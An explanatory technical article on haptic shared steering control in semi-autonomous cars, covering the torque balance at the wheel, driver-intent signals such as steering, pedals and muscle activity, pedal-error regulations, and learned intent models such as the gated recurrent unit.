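# Driver Intent Recognition and Haptic Shared Control in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles

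## How a driver and a car can steer together

In haptic shared control, a driver and a driver-assistance system turn a car's steering wheel at the same time, with the system using an electric motor. The driver feels the motor's pull through the wheel ("haptic" means relating to touch), and sensors detect the driver's pull. Such a system can hold a car in its lane, ease it round a bend or help it into the next lane. It can also push the wrong way if the driver is about to do something its software has not predicted. Driver intent recognition aims to prevent this by estimating the driver's next manoeuvre from their behaviour.

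Lane-keeping assistance can work against a driver who is trying to overtake. A driver is travelling at 70 km/h on a straight motorway, behind a car doing 60 km/h. The assistance is on, so a motor gently turns the wheel back whenever the car strays from the lane centre. The driver steers left to overtake. The system has no information about that decision and detects only that the car is leaving the lane centre, so the motor pulls right.

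Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System*, put drivers in a similar situation in a simulator, with 3.5 m lanes, a suggested speed of about 70 km/h and leading cars that were 5 to 15 km/h slower. They assume a normal lane change lasts about six seconds. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 117 m in that time while moving 3.5 m sideways, so its path is on average less than two degrees from the direction of the lane. The steering movements are small, so a modest pull from a motor can be a large part of what the driver feels.

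### The motor and the driver's job

Most of the hardware is ordinary power steering. In electric power steering, a sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver is turning, a control unit computes how much help to add, and a motor adds it. The sensor is typically a torsion bar, a thin rod that twists slightly under load. *Robust H∞ Position Controller for Steering Systems* (2024) models the sensed torque as the bar's stiffness times the difference in angle between its two ends, plus a damping term for the difference in their speeds.

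Ordinary power steering only amplifies the driver's steering. Lane-keeping assistance can use the same motor to turn the wheel according to the car's position in the lane, whether or not the driver is turning it. The turning force the motor adds for lane keeping is the assistance torque, and the turning force from the driver's hands is the driver torque. Engineers measure both in newton-metres (Nm). On a normal-sized steering wheel, 1 Nm corresponds to a push of about 5 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of half a litre of water.

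SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 1, a system handles either steering or speed on a sustained basis, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels, the driver still watches for hazards, supervises the system and takes over immediately when necessary. A car with sustained steering assistance therefore operates at Level 2 while it is also using adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead. A system that only nudges the car back when it is about to leave the lane falls outside the levels because its interventions are momentary, whereas the assistance in the overtaking case is sustained.

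SAE International defines these roles technically and does not address the law. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) begin with the law, under which drivers of partially automated cars remain responsible for what the car does even though they do less of the driving. These drivers have good reason to want to feel what the motor is doing and to be able to overrule it.

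### The torque balance at the wheel

What the driver feels follows from one equation. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, treat the steering wheel and its mechanism as a single rotating body:

I × α + b × ω = T_driver + T_assist + T_tyres

On the left, I is the moment of inertia, the mechanism's resistance to changes in its speed of rotation, and α is the angular acceleration of the steering wheel. The damping coefficient b describes a drag that grows with ω, how fast the wheel turns. On the right are the driver torque, the assistance torque and the torque that the moving car feeds back through the steering. Most of this last term is self-aligning torque. When the front wheels point away from the direction of travel, the road pushes them back into line, and the steering wheel tends to return to straight ahead.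 In a car with power steering, the boost carries much of that load, so T_tyres is best read as the part that still reaches the driver's hands.

Suppose the driver in the overtaking case holds the wheel still for a moment, turned slightly to the left. The wheel's speed and acceleration are zero, so the left side of the equation is zero and the three torques must cancel. As an illustration, with leftward torques counted as positive, if the tyres feed back −1 Nm and the motor pulls towards the lane centre with another −1 Nm, the driver must supply +2 Nm. If the motor instead pushed left with 0.5 Nm, the driver would need only 0.5 Nm. The wheel angle and the car's path are the same in both cases, but the first takes four times the effort from the driver.

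T_driver is an imperfect measure of intent because it is the torque at the point of contact between hands and wheel, which differs from the torque that the muscles produce. Nishimura and colleagues model the arms with a separate equation, in which the arms' inertia and damping absorb part of the muscle torque before the rest reaches the wheel. If the motor turns the wheel while the driver's relaxed arms rest on it, the arms resist through their inertia alone, and a sensor registers a driver torque although the driver intends nothing. The size of this effect varies because the inertia that the arms add depends on the driver and the firmness of the grip, as *Robust H∞ Position Controller for Steering Systems* points out.

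### Sharing one wheel, blending by wire, taking turns

The torque balance describes haptic shared control, in which the driver and the assistance system both apply torque to the steering wheel. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, define it as an arrangement in which human and automation both exert forces on a control whose position remains the direct input to the vehicle. This direct input lets the driver always feel the actual steering command, because the front wheels follow the steering wheel however the two torques add up. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, call this direct shared control.

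Indirect shared control drops that second part. It suits steer-by-wire cars, which have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. The driver alone turns the steering wheel, a computer reads the angle, and software combines it with the system's own steering command before anything reaches the front wheels. The simplest combination in the review by Wang and colleagues is a weighted average:

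final command = λ × driver's command + (1 − λ) × system's command

Here λ, the driver's share, ranges from 0 to 1. The system's share, 1 − λ, is one form of authority gain, the number that scales how much the system contributes. In haptic shared control, an authority gain scales the assistance torque instead. If λ is 0.6 and the overtaking driver turns the wheel 10° to the left while the system commands 0°, the car steers as if the driver had turned 6°. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) describes the two extremes as manual driving, where the final command always equals the driver's, and automated driving, where it does not depend on the driver's command.

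Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, argue that this blending hides the system's activity from the driver unless the designers add feedback, and that it leaves final authority over the steering with the machine. The driver who turned 10° and got 6° can turn further, but cannot directly feel why the car is responding so little. They also warn that a changing ratio between steering wheel and tyres may force drivers to keep relearning how the car steers. They think the method may work well where the automation is always reliable and the driver is unlikely to steer responsibly, but most drivers who decide to overtake are likely to steer responsibly.

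Under traded control, the driver and the system take turns, whereas under shared control both are active at the same time. The distinction goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots. George and colleagues built a simple version of traded control for their simulator. When the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 Nm, about what a small apple hung on the rim would produce, the automation's authority dropped to zero. Once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the automation torque built up again gradually. In the overtaking case, such a system would stop applying torque almost as soon as the driver steered left, so the driver would change lanes without help or resistance. If the driver then relaxed halfway across, the motor would start steering again a second later, and the system would need a target lane.

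Traded control has advantages when there is enough time for each handover. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the driver can then safely attend to something else, provided the system reliably identifies and announces every situation that needs the driver. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether drivers cope better with wrong guidance under shared or traded control.

### Why researchers proposed sharing

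The case for haptic shared control grew out of problems with automation that people switch on and off. In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005), Griffiths and Gillespie list bumpy transitions between automatic and manual control, operators who miss mode changes, and manual skills that fade without practice and are lacking when the automation fails. They proposed having the automation act through the manual control itself, so that operators have one interface to learn and no modes to track. Their system behaved like a co-pilot with a hand on the wheel who could see the road but not certain obstacles.

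Abbink, Mulder and Boer turned this into a general argument. They trace the persistent problems to the human not understanding the automation and the automation (or its engineers) not understanding the human. They argue that the human should always stay in control, with authority shifting smoothly instead of switching, and should get continuous feedback, interact continuously with the automation, and benefit from it in performance or workload. Forces on a steering wheel can meet all these requirements at once. A driver can ignore a pull on the wheel, give way to it or resist it, and can do so through reflexes and muscle tension before making any deliberate decision. As long as the motor's force stays below what the driver can produce, the driver can override it.

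In an early simulator study by Griffiths and Gillespie, eleven people followed the centreline of a winding road at least 30% more accurately with the motor's help than without it. In a second experiment, the screen stayed blank except for one-second glimpses that drivers called up by pressing a key. The motor's help cut visual demand, as measured by these glimpses, by 29%. However, the simulated car moved at only 15 mph, and the study compared the motor's help only with unaided driving. Abbink, Mulder and Boer conceded that studies usually compared haptic shared control with manual driving and seldom with other automation, tended to assume a flawless controller, and offered little on trust, over-reliance or loss of skill over time. Seven years later, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues called the field's habit of testing systems only on the tasks they were designed for "rather self-confirming",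 and included their own work in the criticism.

### How hard the motor pulls

A designer has to decide how forceful the motor should be. Abbink, Mulder and Boer named this quantity the level of haptic authority. The motor can act like a spring that pulls the steering wheel toward the angle the system has computed as best. Its torque equals the spring's stiffness times the difference between that angle and the angle at which the driver holds the wheel. The stiffness is the level of haptic authority. At zero stiffness the driver steers alone, and if the stiffness is too high for any driver to overpower, the car steers itself.

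Griffiths and Gillespie chose a light spring of 1.2 Nm per radian and capped its torque at 0.82 Nm. A 10° disagreement between driver and system then produces about 0.2 Nm, and the cap takes effect at 39°. A spring ten times as stiff, without a cap, would produce 2.1 Nm at 10°. The stiff spring holds the lane better when driver and system agree but is much harder to overpower when they do not. Abbink, Mulder and Boer found that none of the studies with a fixed level included a rationale for the forces chosen, and that trial and error seemed to be the usual method.

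The level can also vary while the car is moving. In an early lane-keeping system from their laboratory, it rose as the car approached the edge of its lane. That makes sense when the driver is drifting out of the lane, but in the overtaking case, the wheel stiffens as the driver deliberately steers toward the lane line.

### Two lanes, two opposite torques

Adjusting the level of haptic authority can weaken or strengthen a pull in the wrong direction but cannot reverse it, because the direction depends on which lane the system is aiming for.

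A simple assistance system applies a torque in proportion to the distance between the target and a point some way ahead of the car. The Delft lane-keeping system used a point 0.7 seconds ahead, which is 13.6 m at 19.4 m/s. Shortly after the driver begins to overtake, the car might be 0.5 m left of the centre of its lane and angled 2° to the left, which puts the look-ahead point about 1 m left of centre. If the target is the centre of the driver's own lane, the error is 1 m and the motor pulls right. If the target is the centre of the left lane, 3.5 m from the centre of the driver's own, the error is 2.5 m and the motor pulls left. Changing the target reverses the torque whenever the look-ahead point is between the two lane centres, which is most of the manoeuvre.

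The car's position does not determine which target is correct, because a driver who has dozed off and a driver who has begun to overtake can put the car in the same place at the same angle. The first driver needs a pull to the right, while the second needs a pull to the left, or at least no resistance.

One way to handle conflicts between the driver and the car over steering is to keep the motor weak enough for the driver to overpower. Griffiths and Gillespie did this, and placed obstacles on the centreline that only the driver could avoid. According to Abbink, Mulder and Boer, drivers with the assistance worked harder and hit more of these obstacles than drivers without it, even though the pull was light. Another way is to switch the assistance off when the driver uses the turn signal, which is a clear declaration of intent. However, drivers sometimes forget to signal, and then the motor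 resists their steering. Once the assistance is off, drivers also lose its benefits until they turn it back on.

The remaining option is for the system to infer the manoeuvre from what the driver does. A Delft design by Tsoi, Mulder and Abbink changed the target lane based on the surroundings and the forces on the steering wheel. Changing lanes felt to drivers like pushing the car over a low hill, which was less steep when they used the turn signal. Yan and colleagues trained a model on driving data to predict the lane change, so that the motor could help with it from the start. Both designs depend on an intent estimate, a continuously updated estimate, often a probability, of which manoeuvre the driver is about to make.

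An intent estimate can be wrong in two ways. In a missed lane change, the driver means to change lanes but the system estimates lane keeping, so the motor resists, as it does at the start of the overtaking case. In a false lane change, the driver means to stay in the lane but the system estimates a lane change, so the motor starts to steer the car out of the lane. The system has little time to correct either error. A normal lane change takes about six seconds, so if the correct estimate arrives after two seconds, the motor has already pulled the wrong way for a third of the manoeuvre.

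## What steering, pedals and other signals reveal about the driver's next manoeuvre

To pull in the correct direction from the start of a lane change, the motor needs a correct estimate of the driver's intent before the car starts to move sideways. The clues appear in a rough order. Most drivers first look in the mirrors and over the shoulder, switch on the turn signal and adjust their speed to fit a gap. Then they apply force to the steering wheel, the wheel turns, the car rotates and it moves sideways. The early clues leave time to act but have many other possible explanations, and the less ambiguous ones appear only once the manoeuvre is under way.

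### Before the hands move

Drivers check the mirrors early because they need to know whether the next lane is free. A camera facing the driver can follow the eyes or, more easily, the head, although a quick mirror glance may move only the eyes. Models that combine cabin video with the view of the road, digital maps and GPS have predicted lane changes up to 3.5 seconds before the manoeuvre, with over 80% accuracy. Those 3.5 seconds are the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the designer sets the model to predict.

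A single mirror glance is weak evidence that a driver is about to change lanes. Suppose a driver looks in the left mirror every 20 seconds and moves to the left lane every three minutes. Even if a glance precedes every lane change, only one glance in nine leads to one. A lane change is more likely if there is a slower car ahead or the driver glances again soon after the first look. But a driver who intends to change lanes may also look, find the lane occupied and stay put. If a motor started to help with the steering at that point, it would steer toward another car.

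The turn signal shows explicitly that the driver intends to manoeuvre, and in which direction. However, some drivers switch it on only as they start to steer, and others never do. It can also indicate a motorway exit or a turn at a junction, which requires a different path from a lane change.

Speed is a subtler clue. In the overtaking case, a driver at 70 km/h closes on a car doing 60 km/h at about 2.8 metres per second, and would take about 14 seconds to cover a 40 m gap. Most drivers who mean to stay behind will ease off the accelerator in that time. A driver who holds it steady or presses harder has probably decided to overtake. However, a driver who has not noticed the slower car will also hold the pedal steady, and needs a different kind of help.

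### Once the wheel turns

The remaining signals follow from mechanics, so a calculation can show how far apart they arrive. Take the same lane change as before, 3.5 m sideways in six seconds at 70 km/h, and assume the driver steers smoothly. A common formula for such a path gives the sideways distance y after t seconds as

y = W × [t/T − sin(2πt/T) / 2π]

where W is the lane width, T is the duration, and the sine takes its angle in radians. From the path's curvature one can work out the angle of the steering wheel. The table assumes a car with 2.7 m between its axles and a steering wheel that turns 15° for every degree at the front wheels, and it ignores tyre slip. Engineers call the car's rotation about its vertical axis yaw, and the yaw angle here is the angle between the car and its lane.

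| Time since steering began | Steering-wheel angle | Yaw angle | Distance moved sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.9° | 0.2° | 1 cm |
| 1.0 s | 3.2° | 0.9° | 10 cm |
| 1.5 s | 3.8° | 1.7° | 32 cm |
| 2.2 s | 2.8° | 2.9° | 87 cm |

Half a second into a lane change, the steering wheel has turned to half its largest angle, but the car has moved sideways by only about a centimetre or two. Lateral position becomes informative much later because ordinary wandering within a lane easily covers 20 or 30 cm. Driver torque changes slightly before the steering angle because the driver must push the wheel before it turns.

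In the last row, a car 1.8 m wide has roughly reached the lane line. Published lead times are hard to compare because counting back from the line crossing instead of the first steering movement changes the figure by about two seconds for the same lane change. A model that recognises the manoeuvre two seconds before the crossing may have done so only after the driver began to steer. Researchers who combined head movement with signals from adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warning and lane-departure warning found the lane-departure signals most useful in the last 1.5 seconds, which fits the table if they timed the lane change from the line crossing.

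Steering is more specific than gaze because, on a straight road, an alert driver rarely holds the wheel a few degrees to the left for more than a second except to change lanes. On a bend, this car would need the same 3.8° shown in the table just to follow a curve with a radius of about 620 m, so a model needs the shape of the road as well as the steering signals. In *Data-driven human driver lateral control models*, Okamoto and Tsiotras (2019) used road curvature, yaw rate, steering-wheel angle, previous torque, and the angle between where the car points and where it travels, all from the previous second, to predict driver torque.

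These signals can also reveal who is driving. Okamoto and Tsiotras mention earlier researchers who identified individual drivers from the data on a car's internal network and warned of a threat to privacy.

### Measuring the driver's torque

Cars with electric power steering already measure something close to driver torque with the torsion bar, which typically sits between the steering wheel and the motor. Everything above the bar, mainly the steering wheel itself, obeys a smaller version of the torque balance:

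T_driver = T_bar + I_wheel × α + b_wheel × ω

T_bar is the torque in the torsion bar, I_wheel and b_wheel are the inertia and damping of the parts above it, and α and ω are the wheel's angular acceleration and speed, as before. When the wheel is still, the last two terms are zero and the sensor measures the driver torque directly. When the motor turns the wheel, the sensor registers torque even if the driver's hands are off the wheel and T_driver is zero, because the bar has to turn the steering wheel.

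The size of this error depends on how quickly the wheel accelerates. If a motor swings a steering wheel with a plausible inertia of 0.04 kg·m² by 10° either way once a second, the peak acceleration is 6.9 radians per second squared, and the sensor registers about 0.28 Nm with nobody touching the wheel. That is more than the 0.2 Nm at which the automation in George and colleagues' simulator gave up its authority. In the gentle lane change in the table, inertia contributes only a few thousandths of a newton-metre, and friction above the sensor is likely to be the larger error. False readings are therefore mostly a problem during quick corrections and automatic swerves.

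Engineers estimate the driver torque with an observer, a model of the steering column that runs in software alongside the real one. An extended state observer treats the driver torque as an extra unknown that changes slowly. It starts with a guess, then uses the measured angle at the motor's end of the torsion bar to calculate how the steering wheel should move and, from that, what the torsion bar sensor should read. If the real reading differs, the observer corrects its guess in proportion to the difference. It repeats this many times a second. Correcting more strongly makes the estimate faster but noisier. A controller that has to recognise a driver taking over therefore usually waits until the estimate has stayed above a threshold for some tens of milliseconds.

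Other observers use motor current and steering angle. The current shows how hard the motor is pushing, and the angle shows how the column responds. Any movement that the motor does not explain must come from the driver or the road. One equation cannot separate the two, so this approach also needs a model of the tyre torque, and an error in that model is mistaken for torque from the driver. Okamoto and Tsiotras had to estimate torque from the angle because cheap driving simulators measure the steering angle but not the torque. They suspect this limitation is partly why so few researchers have worked on haptic shared control. Their method also estimates the properties of the steering wheel.

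Even if measured perfectly, T_driver would not reflect intent alone, because drivers push less when the motor pushes with them. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2020), ten people made the same double lane change with and without guidance. Their root-mean-square torque fell from 1.10 Nm unaided to 0.60 Nm with strong guidance, so a torque threshold tuned on unaided driving would be too high for assisted driving.

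### Reading the muscles

Electromyography (EMG) avoids part of this problem. Electrodes on the skin detect the electrical activity that makes a muscle contract, which begins slightly before the muscle produces force. If the motor turns the wheel while the driver's arms are relaxed, the torsion bar registers torque but the muscles show little electrical activity. EMG can help to distinguish a driver who is steering from one whose relaxed arms are resisting the wheel's movement.

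Wang and colleagues used grip strength to set the strength of the assistance. Each driver wore a forearm armband with eight sensors that measured how firmly they gripped the wheel. In one condition, the authority gain fell from 1 to 0 as grip rose from nothing to the driver's maximum. In another, it rose from 0 to 1. They compared both conditions with unaided driving and with fixed gains of 1 and 0.5.

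They reported that guidance that weakened as drivers gripped harder gave drivers a lower workload and a smaller risk of leaving the lane than unaided driving or fixed guidance. The lane results are less clear. At the end of the first lane change, drivers were on average 0.28 m from the lane centre with this guidance, 0.34 m with the fixed gain of 1 and 0.44 m unaided, but only the difference from unaided driving was statistically significant. Drivers used only about 8% of their maximum grip in every condition, so the adaptive gain averaged about 0.92. This may explain the lack of a significant difference from fixed guidance, since the adaptive guidance was almost as strong most of the time.

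The procedure shows why EMG has remained in the laboratory. Each person had to put on the armband, calibrate it, and squeeze the steering wheel as hard as possible for two seconds, three times, to provide a reference, which few car owners would do before driving to work. All ten participants were men aged 20 to 25, and most drove less than once a week. Forearm grip also doesn't indicate which way the driver is steering, since people can grip hard while turning either way or holding the wheel still. To get the direction, researchers attach electrodes to the chest, shoulder and upper arm. Some of the resulting models predict steering well, but the data came from sessions in which drivers turned the wheel back and forth in a steady rhythm, which is far easier to predict than driving in traffic.

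### What the pedals reveal

Pedal signals need no extra equipment, because the car already measures how far the driver presses the accelerator. Position alone is a poor guide to urgency, since a driver climbing a hill may hold the pedal far down for a minute without hurrying. Measuring how fast the pedal moves as well gives a better indication of urgency.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Torque control strategy of electric racing car based on acceleration intention recognition*, sorted pedal movements into gentle, normal and emergency acceleration using only the pedal's position and its rate of change, each scaled from 0 to 1. One sample with the pedal at 0.71 and a rate of 0.17 counts as normal acceleration, while another with the pedal at only 0.64 but a rate of 0.99 counts as an emergency. Their first model classified 55 of 60 test samples correctly, which rose to 59 after they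 tuned its settings. All 200 samples came from simulated driving cycles. The result shows that the two measurements can separate the three categories as the researchers defined them, which is easier than working out what a real driver wants.

A driver slowing gently eases off the accelerator and may not brake at all, while an alarmed driver lifts off abruptly and stamps on the brake. Brake assist, a common feature in production cars, treats a fast stamp as an emergency and adds brake pressure, since many drivers brake quickly but not hard enough. Natsume (2025), in *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication*, compared the two pedals in a simulator where drivers followed a car that repeatedly sped up and slowed down in urban and motorway settings. Drivers pressed the brake significantly faster than the accelerator, measured both by pedal speed and by how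 quickly the force on the pedal grew.

A haptic accelerator pedal has a motor, so it can also send signals to the driver's foot. Lee, Kim and Choi (2021), in *Driving Skill Modeling Using Neural Networks for Performance-based Haptic Assistance*, built one for a simulator. Its basic resistance comes from a virtual spring of 0.2 Nm per degree, which is compressed by 5° even when the pedal is up. The resistance therefore rises from 1 Nm at the top of the pedal's travel to 3 Nm at the bottom, 10° lower. Beyond that, a second spring ten times as stiff imitates the floor. A small damping torque opposes fast movement.

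To guide the driver, the pedal needs a target position, which Lee and colleagues produced with a neural network trained on five experienced drivers. The motor torque depends on the difference between the target and the driver's pedal position, much as it does in lane keeping, and the driver can still press through the resistance. Unlike a hand on a steering wheel, a foot rests on the pedal without gripping it, so the motor can push the foot up but cannot pull it down. The pedal can therefore clearly discourage acceleration, but it can encourage it only by offering less resistance.

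In their experiment, guidance helped novices steer more like the experienced drivers but did not improve their use of the pedals. The task may partly explain this, since the experienced drivers held 60 km/h and did not use the brake, so there was little pedal skill to pass on.

### When the foot is on the wrong pedal

All the signals so far are incomplete evidence of what the driver wants. When a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake, the pedal signal indicates the opposite of what the driver wants. The car surges forward, the driver believes the brake is failing, and the natural reaction is to press harder. An intent model that treats acceleration toward a slower car as a sign of overtaking would classify this driver as overtaking.

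In *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, Smith, Sherony and colleagues looked for pedal mistakes in data from the recorders that store a car's last seconds before a crash. After weighting their sample to represent crashes more broadly, they found evidence of such mistakes in 4.6% of crashes, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.2%. In over half of these cases, the driver made the mistake less than two seconds before the collision. More than a quarter of the drivers had the accelerator at 99% or above, and more than an eighth pressed both pedals at once. The researchers assumed that hard acceleration from a full stop or at a junction was deliberate, so they will have missed any mistakes made in those situations.

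The simplest way to detect a pedal error is to compare the driver's use of the pedal with the car's surroundings. If sensors find a wall a metre ahead and the driver floors the accelerator, the car can safely treat this as a mistake. In 2020 Toyota introduced a system that can detect the error without an obstacle. Its engineers compared accidents caused by pedal errors with data from its connected cars, and removed the cases in which drivers needed to accelerate hard, such as turning right (across oncoming traffic in Japan) or pulling away from a brief stop. This left a pattern that the car could treat as an error.

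According to Carscoops' *Toyota Fights Throttle Misapplication With New Acceleration Suppression System* (2020), Toyota's system does not intervene when the turn signal is on or after the driver has pressed the brake, presumably because a driver who is signalling has a manoeuvre in mind and one who has just braked knows where the brake is. The system works only if the driver unlocks the car with a special key, which Toyota sold as an option for people worried about their driving, so false alarms affect only people who have chosen to accept them.

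False alarms are the main difficulty, because a car that fails to accelerate while crossing a junction puts its driver in danger. Natsume suggests that detection would improve if the thresholds also depended on the car's speed and its speed relative to other vehicles, perhaps using machine learning to set the values.

### The rules on pedal error

The United Nations now has a technical standard for these systems, which it calls acceleration control for pedal error. Japan proposed the standard in 2022. It entered into force on 23 June 2025, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175*. UN vehicle regulations set out how a system earns approval, and each country decides whether to make it compulsory.

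*ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*, from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), outlines the international standard for devices that limit acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal. In the test, the car stands 1.0 m and then 1.5 m from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would be going without the obstacle.

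Which limit is stricter depends on the car's acceleration. A car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared would cover 1.5 m in a second and arrive at 10.8 km/h. The 30% rule then sets a limit of about 7.6 km/h, which is stricter than the 8 km/h cap. A car with twice the acceleration would reach about 15 km/h over the same distance, so the 8 km/h cap is stricter.

In Japan this first version applies to new models of passenger car without a clutch pedal from 1 September 2028, and a year later for imports. The ministry tightened it in January 2026, following an amendment to the UN regulation that took effect on 11 January, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026). According to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026), the rule now also covers goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes, pedestrians as obstacles, and cars creeping forward with the brake released. A car passes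 the creeping test if it avoids the obstacle or has cut its acceleration by the time it hits it. The tightened version applies to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032.

The test probably does not match real mistakes. Transport Canada (2026) examined recorder data from 14 real pedal-error crashes and found that the regulation would not have required the system to intervene in any of them. An earlier account of the same crashes, which Canada gave to a UN group in November 2025, reported that "only a few" would have triggered it. The Canadian researchers plan to study obstacles more than 1.5 m away, how fast and how far drivers press the pedal, and how well radar detects walls. The regulation also covers only cars that are standing still or creeping, whereas the *Pedal Misapplication Study* by TRL, a British transport research company, notes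 that the error occurs at every stage of a drive.

No vehicle had a certificate under the regulation by May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026), although several manufacturers already sell cars with such systems. The systems use sonar, cameras or radar, and buyers cannot compare them because each company defines performance in its own way. A separate UN group is drafting a global technical regulation, a parallel standard for countries, such as Canada and the United States, that do not use the UN regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's September 2026 meeting discussed unwanted activation at junctions and at railway crossings, where a car that will not accelerate may strand its driver on the tracks.

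South Korea's transport ministry also proposed in October 2025 to require pedal misoperation prevention devices in passenger cars from January 2029 and in light vans and trucks a year later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*. Financial News' *Certification Standards for Pedal Misapplication Prevention Devices Take Effect on August 27* (2026) reports that a certification standard now exists for devices added to cars already on the road. Korean researchers are measuring how fast drivers pressed the pedal in nine real crashes. The crash recorders store ten readings a second, so a stamp on the pedal that lasts a fifth of a second leaves only two or three readings from which to judge its speed.

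## How a learned model turns those signals into an intent estimate

A mirror glance, a steady foot on the accelerator and a few degrees of steering are each ambiguous, but all three within a few seconds usually mean a lane change. A learned model gets its rules for combining such signals from examples. Researchers record people driving, note what each driver did next, and run software that adjusts the model until its output matches the record. If an engineer wrote the rules by hand, such as counting 3° of left steering for a second as a lane change, they would need exceptions for bends, crosswinds and drivers who steer gently.

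### Hidden Markov models and support vector machines

In 2000, Kuge and colleagues applied hidden Markov models, then the standard tool in speech recognition, to steering signals to distinguish lane keeping from normal and emergency lane changes. Such a model treats the manoeuvre as a hidden state that produces the observed signals. It stores the probability that the driver moves from one state to another between readings, and the probability of each reading in each state.

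Suppose the model gives a 5% chance of a lane change, and the next steering reading is eight times as likely in a lane change as in lane keeping. If we ignore the small chance that the driver switches state between readings, the odds of a lane change rise from 1:19 to 8:19, or 30%. Another reading like it raises them to 64:19, or 77%.

This arithmetic assumes that every reading is independent evidence. Steering readings a sixtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if a model counts each one separately, its confidence rises too quickly. The designer also has to define the driver's states in advance, which *Driver Steering Intention Prediction for Human-Machine Shared Systems of Intelligent Vehicles* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a limit on how well these models generalise.

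A support vector machine doesn't use states. The designer summarizes the last few seconds of driving as a short list of numbers, such as the average steering angle and the distance to the lane line, and treats that list as a point in space. Training then finds the boundary that separates lane changes from lane keeping by the widest margin. Some versions also give a probability for each manoeuvre. The method's weakness is that the summary can lose the order of events, since a glance followed by steering can produce the same averages as steering followed by a glance.

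Recurrent neural networks preserve the order of the readings by processing them one at a time. At each step, they update a list of numbers, the hidden state, using the new reading and the previous state. In the simplest version, however, the influence of an early reading tends to fade during training. If it shrinks by 3% a step, only 0.4% is left after 180 steps. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes two designs, the long short-term memory unit (LSTM) and the newer, simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU), that reduce this problem by controlling how much of the state changes at each step. Yan and colleagues chose the GRU.

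### What the network has to predict

Yan and colleagues' network repeatedly predicts whether the car will cross a lane boundary within the next three seconds. The correct answer for each moment, called its label, is 1 if the car crossed a boundary in the three seconds that followed and 0 if it stayed in its lane. Software can assign the labels after a drive by looking up what the car did.

Labels of this kind are easy to collect because nobody has to question the driver, but they record only whether the car crossed the line, and the driver's intent is assumed from that. The label is 0 when a driver who means to overtake spots a motorcycle and stays in lane, and 1 when a driver dozes off and drifts over the line. A system that followed these labels perfectly would treat the drift as intended and help steer the dozing driver into the next lane.

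The choice of three seconds limits how early the network can give a warning. In the earlier example of a six-second lane change, the centre of the car reaches the line after three seconds. The label therefore switches to 1 just as the driver starts to steer if the centre defines the crossing, or about 0.8 seconds earlier if the side of the car does. Either way, most of the moments labelled 1 come after the wheel has begun to turn, so a network that responded only to steering could still get most of them right.

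At each moment, the network receives the last three seconds of six signals: the sideways rotation of the driver's head, acceleration, speed, steering-wheel angle, distance to the adjacent lane and the car's yaw angle. At 60 readings a second, that makes 180 time steps and 1,080 numbers. Yan and colleagues wanted the window to include the mirror checks and changes in speed that come before a lane change. The network does not receive the turn signal, the driver torque or the distance to the car ahead, so in the overtaking case it has no direct information about the slower car that prompted the manoeuvre.

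The examples came from nine people aged 19 to 26, who drove behind slower cars on a simulated expressway. They made 432 lane changes, 236 from left to right and 196 from right to left. The researchers used 19,000 samples from the recordings to train the network and 3,800 to check it during training. For the final test, they used about 2,200 samples from the last half-hour of three people's driving.

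How researchers split the samples matters, because two windows a sixtieth of a second apart share 179 of their 180 time steps. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the network can score well by memorising the training samples. Yan and colleagues avoided this particular problem by taking their test samples from a separate stretch of driving.

### One step of a gated recurrent unit

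The hidden state starts at zero, and the network then updates it 180 times, once for each time step. Call the six new readings x, the state before the update h_old and the state after it h_new. In Chung and colleagues' version, each update takes four lines:

z = σ(W_z x + U_z h_old)

r = σ(W_r x + U_r h_old)

c = tanh(W x + U (r ⊙ h_old))

h_new = (1 − z) ⊙ h_old + z ⊙ c

Each W and U is a table of weights that are learned in training and then stay fixed. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number.

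The first line calculates the update gate, z, which sets how much of the state to replace. The reset gate, r, sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate, c, the proposed new content. When r is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current readings, which is useful after a lane change, when the evidence for it is out of date. The last line mixes the old state and the candidate in the proportions given by z.

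Suppose one number in the state is 0.8 and its candidate is −0.2. If z is 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.70, which is close to the old value. If z is 0.9, the new value is −0.10.

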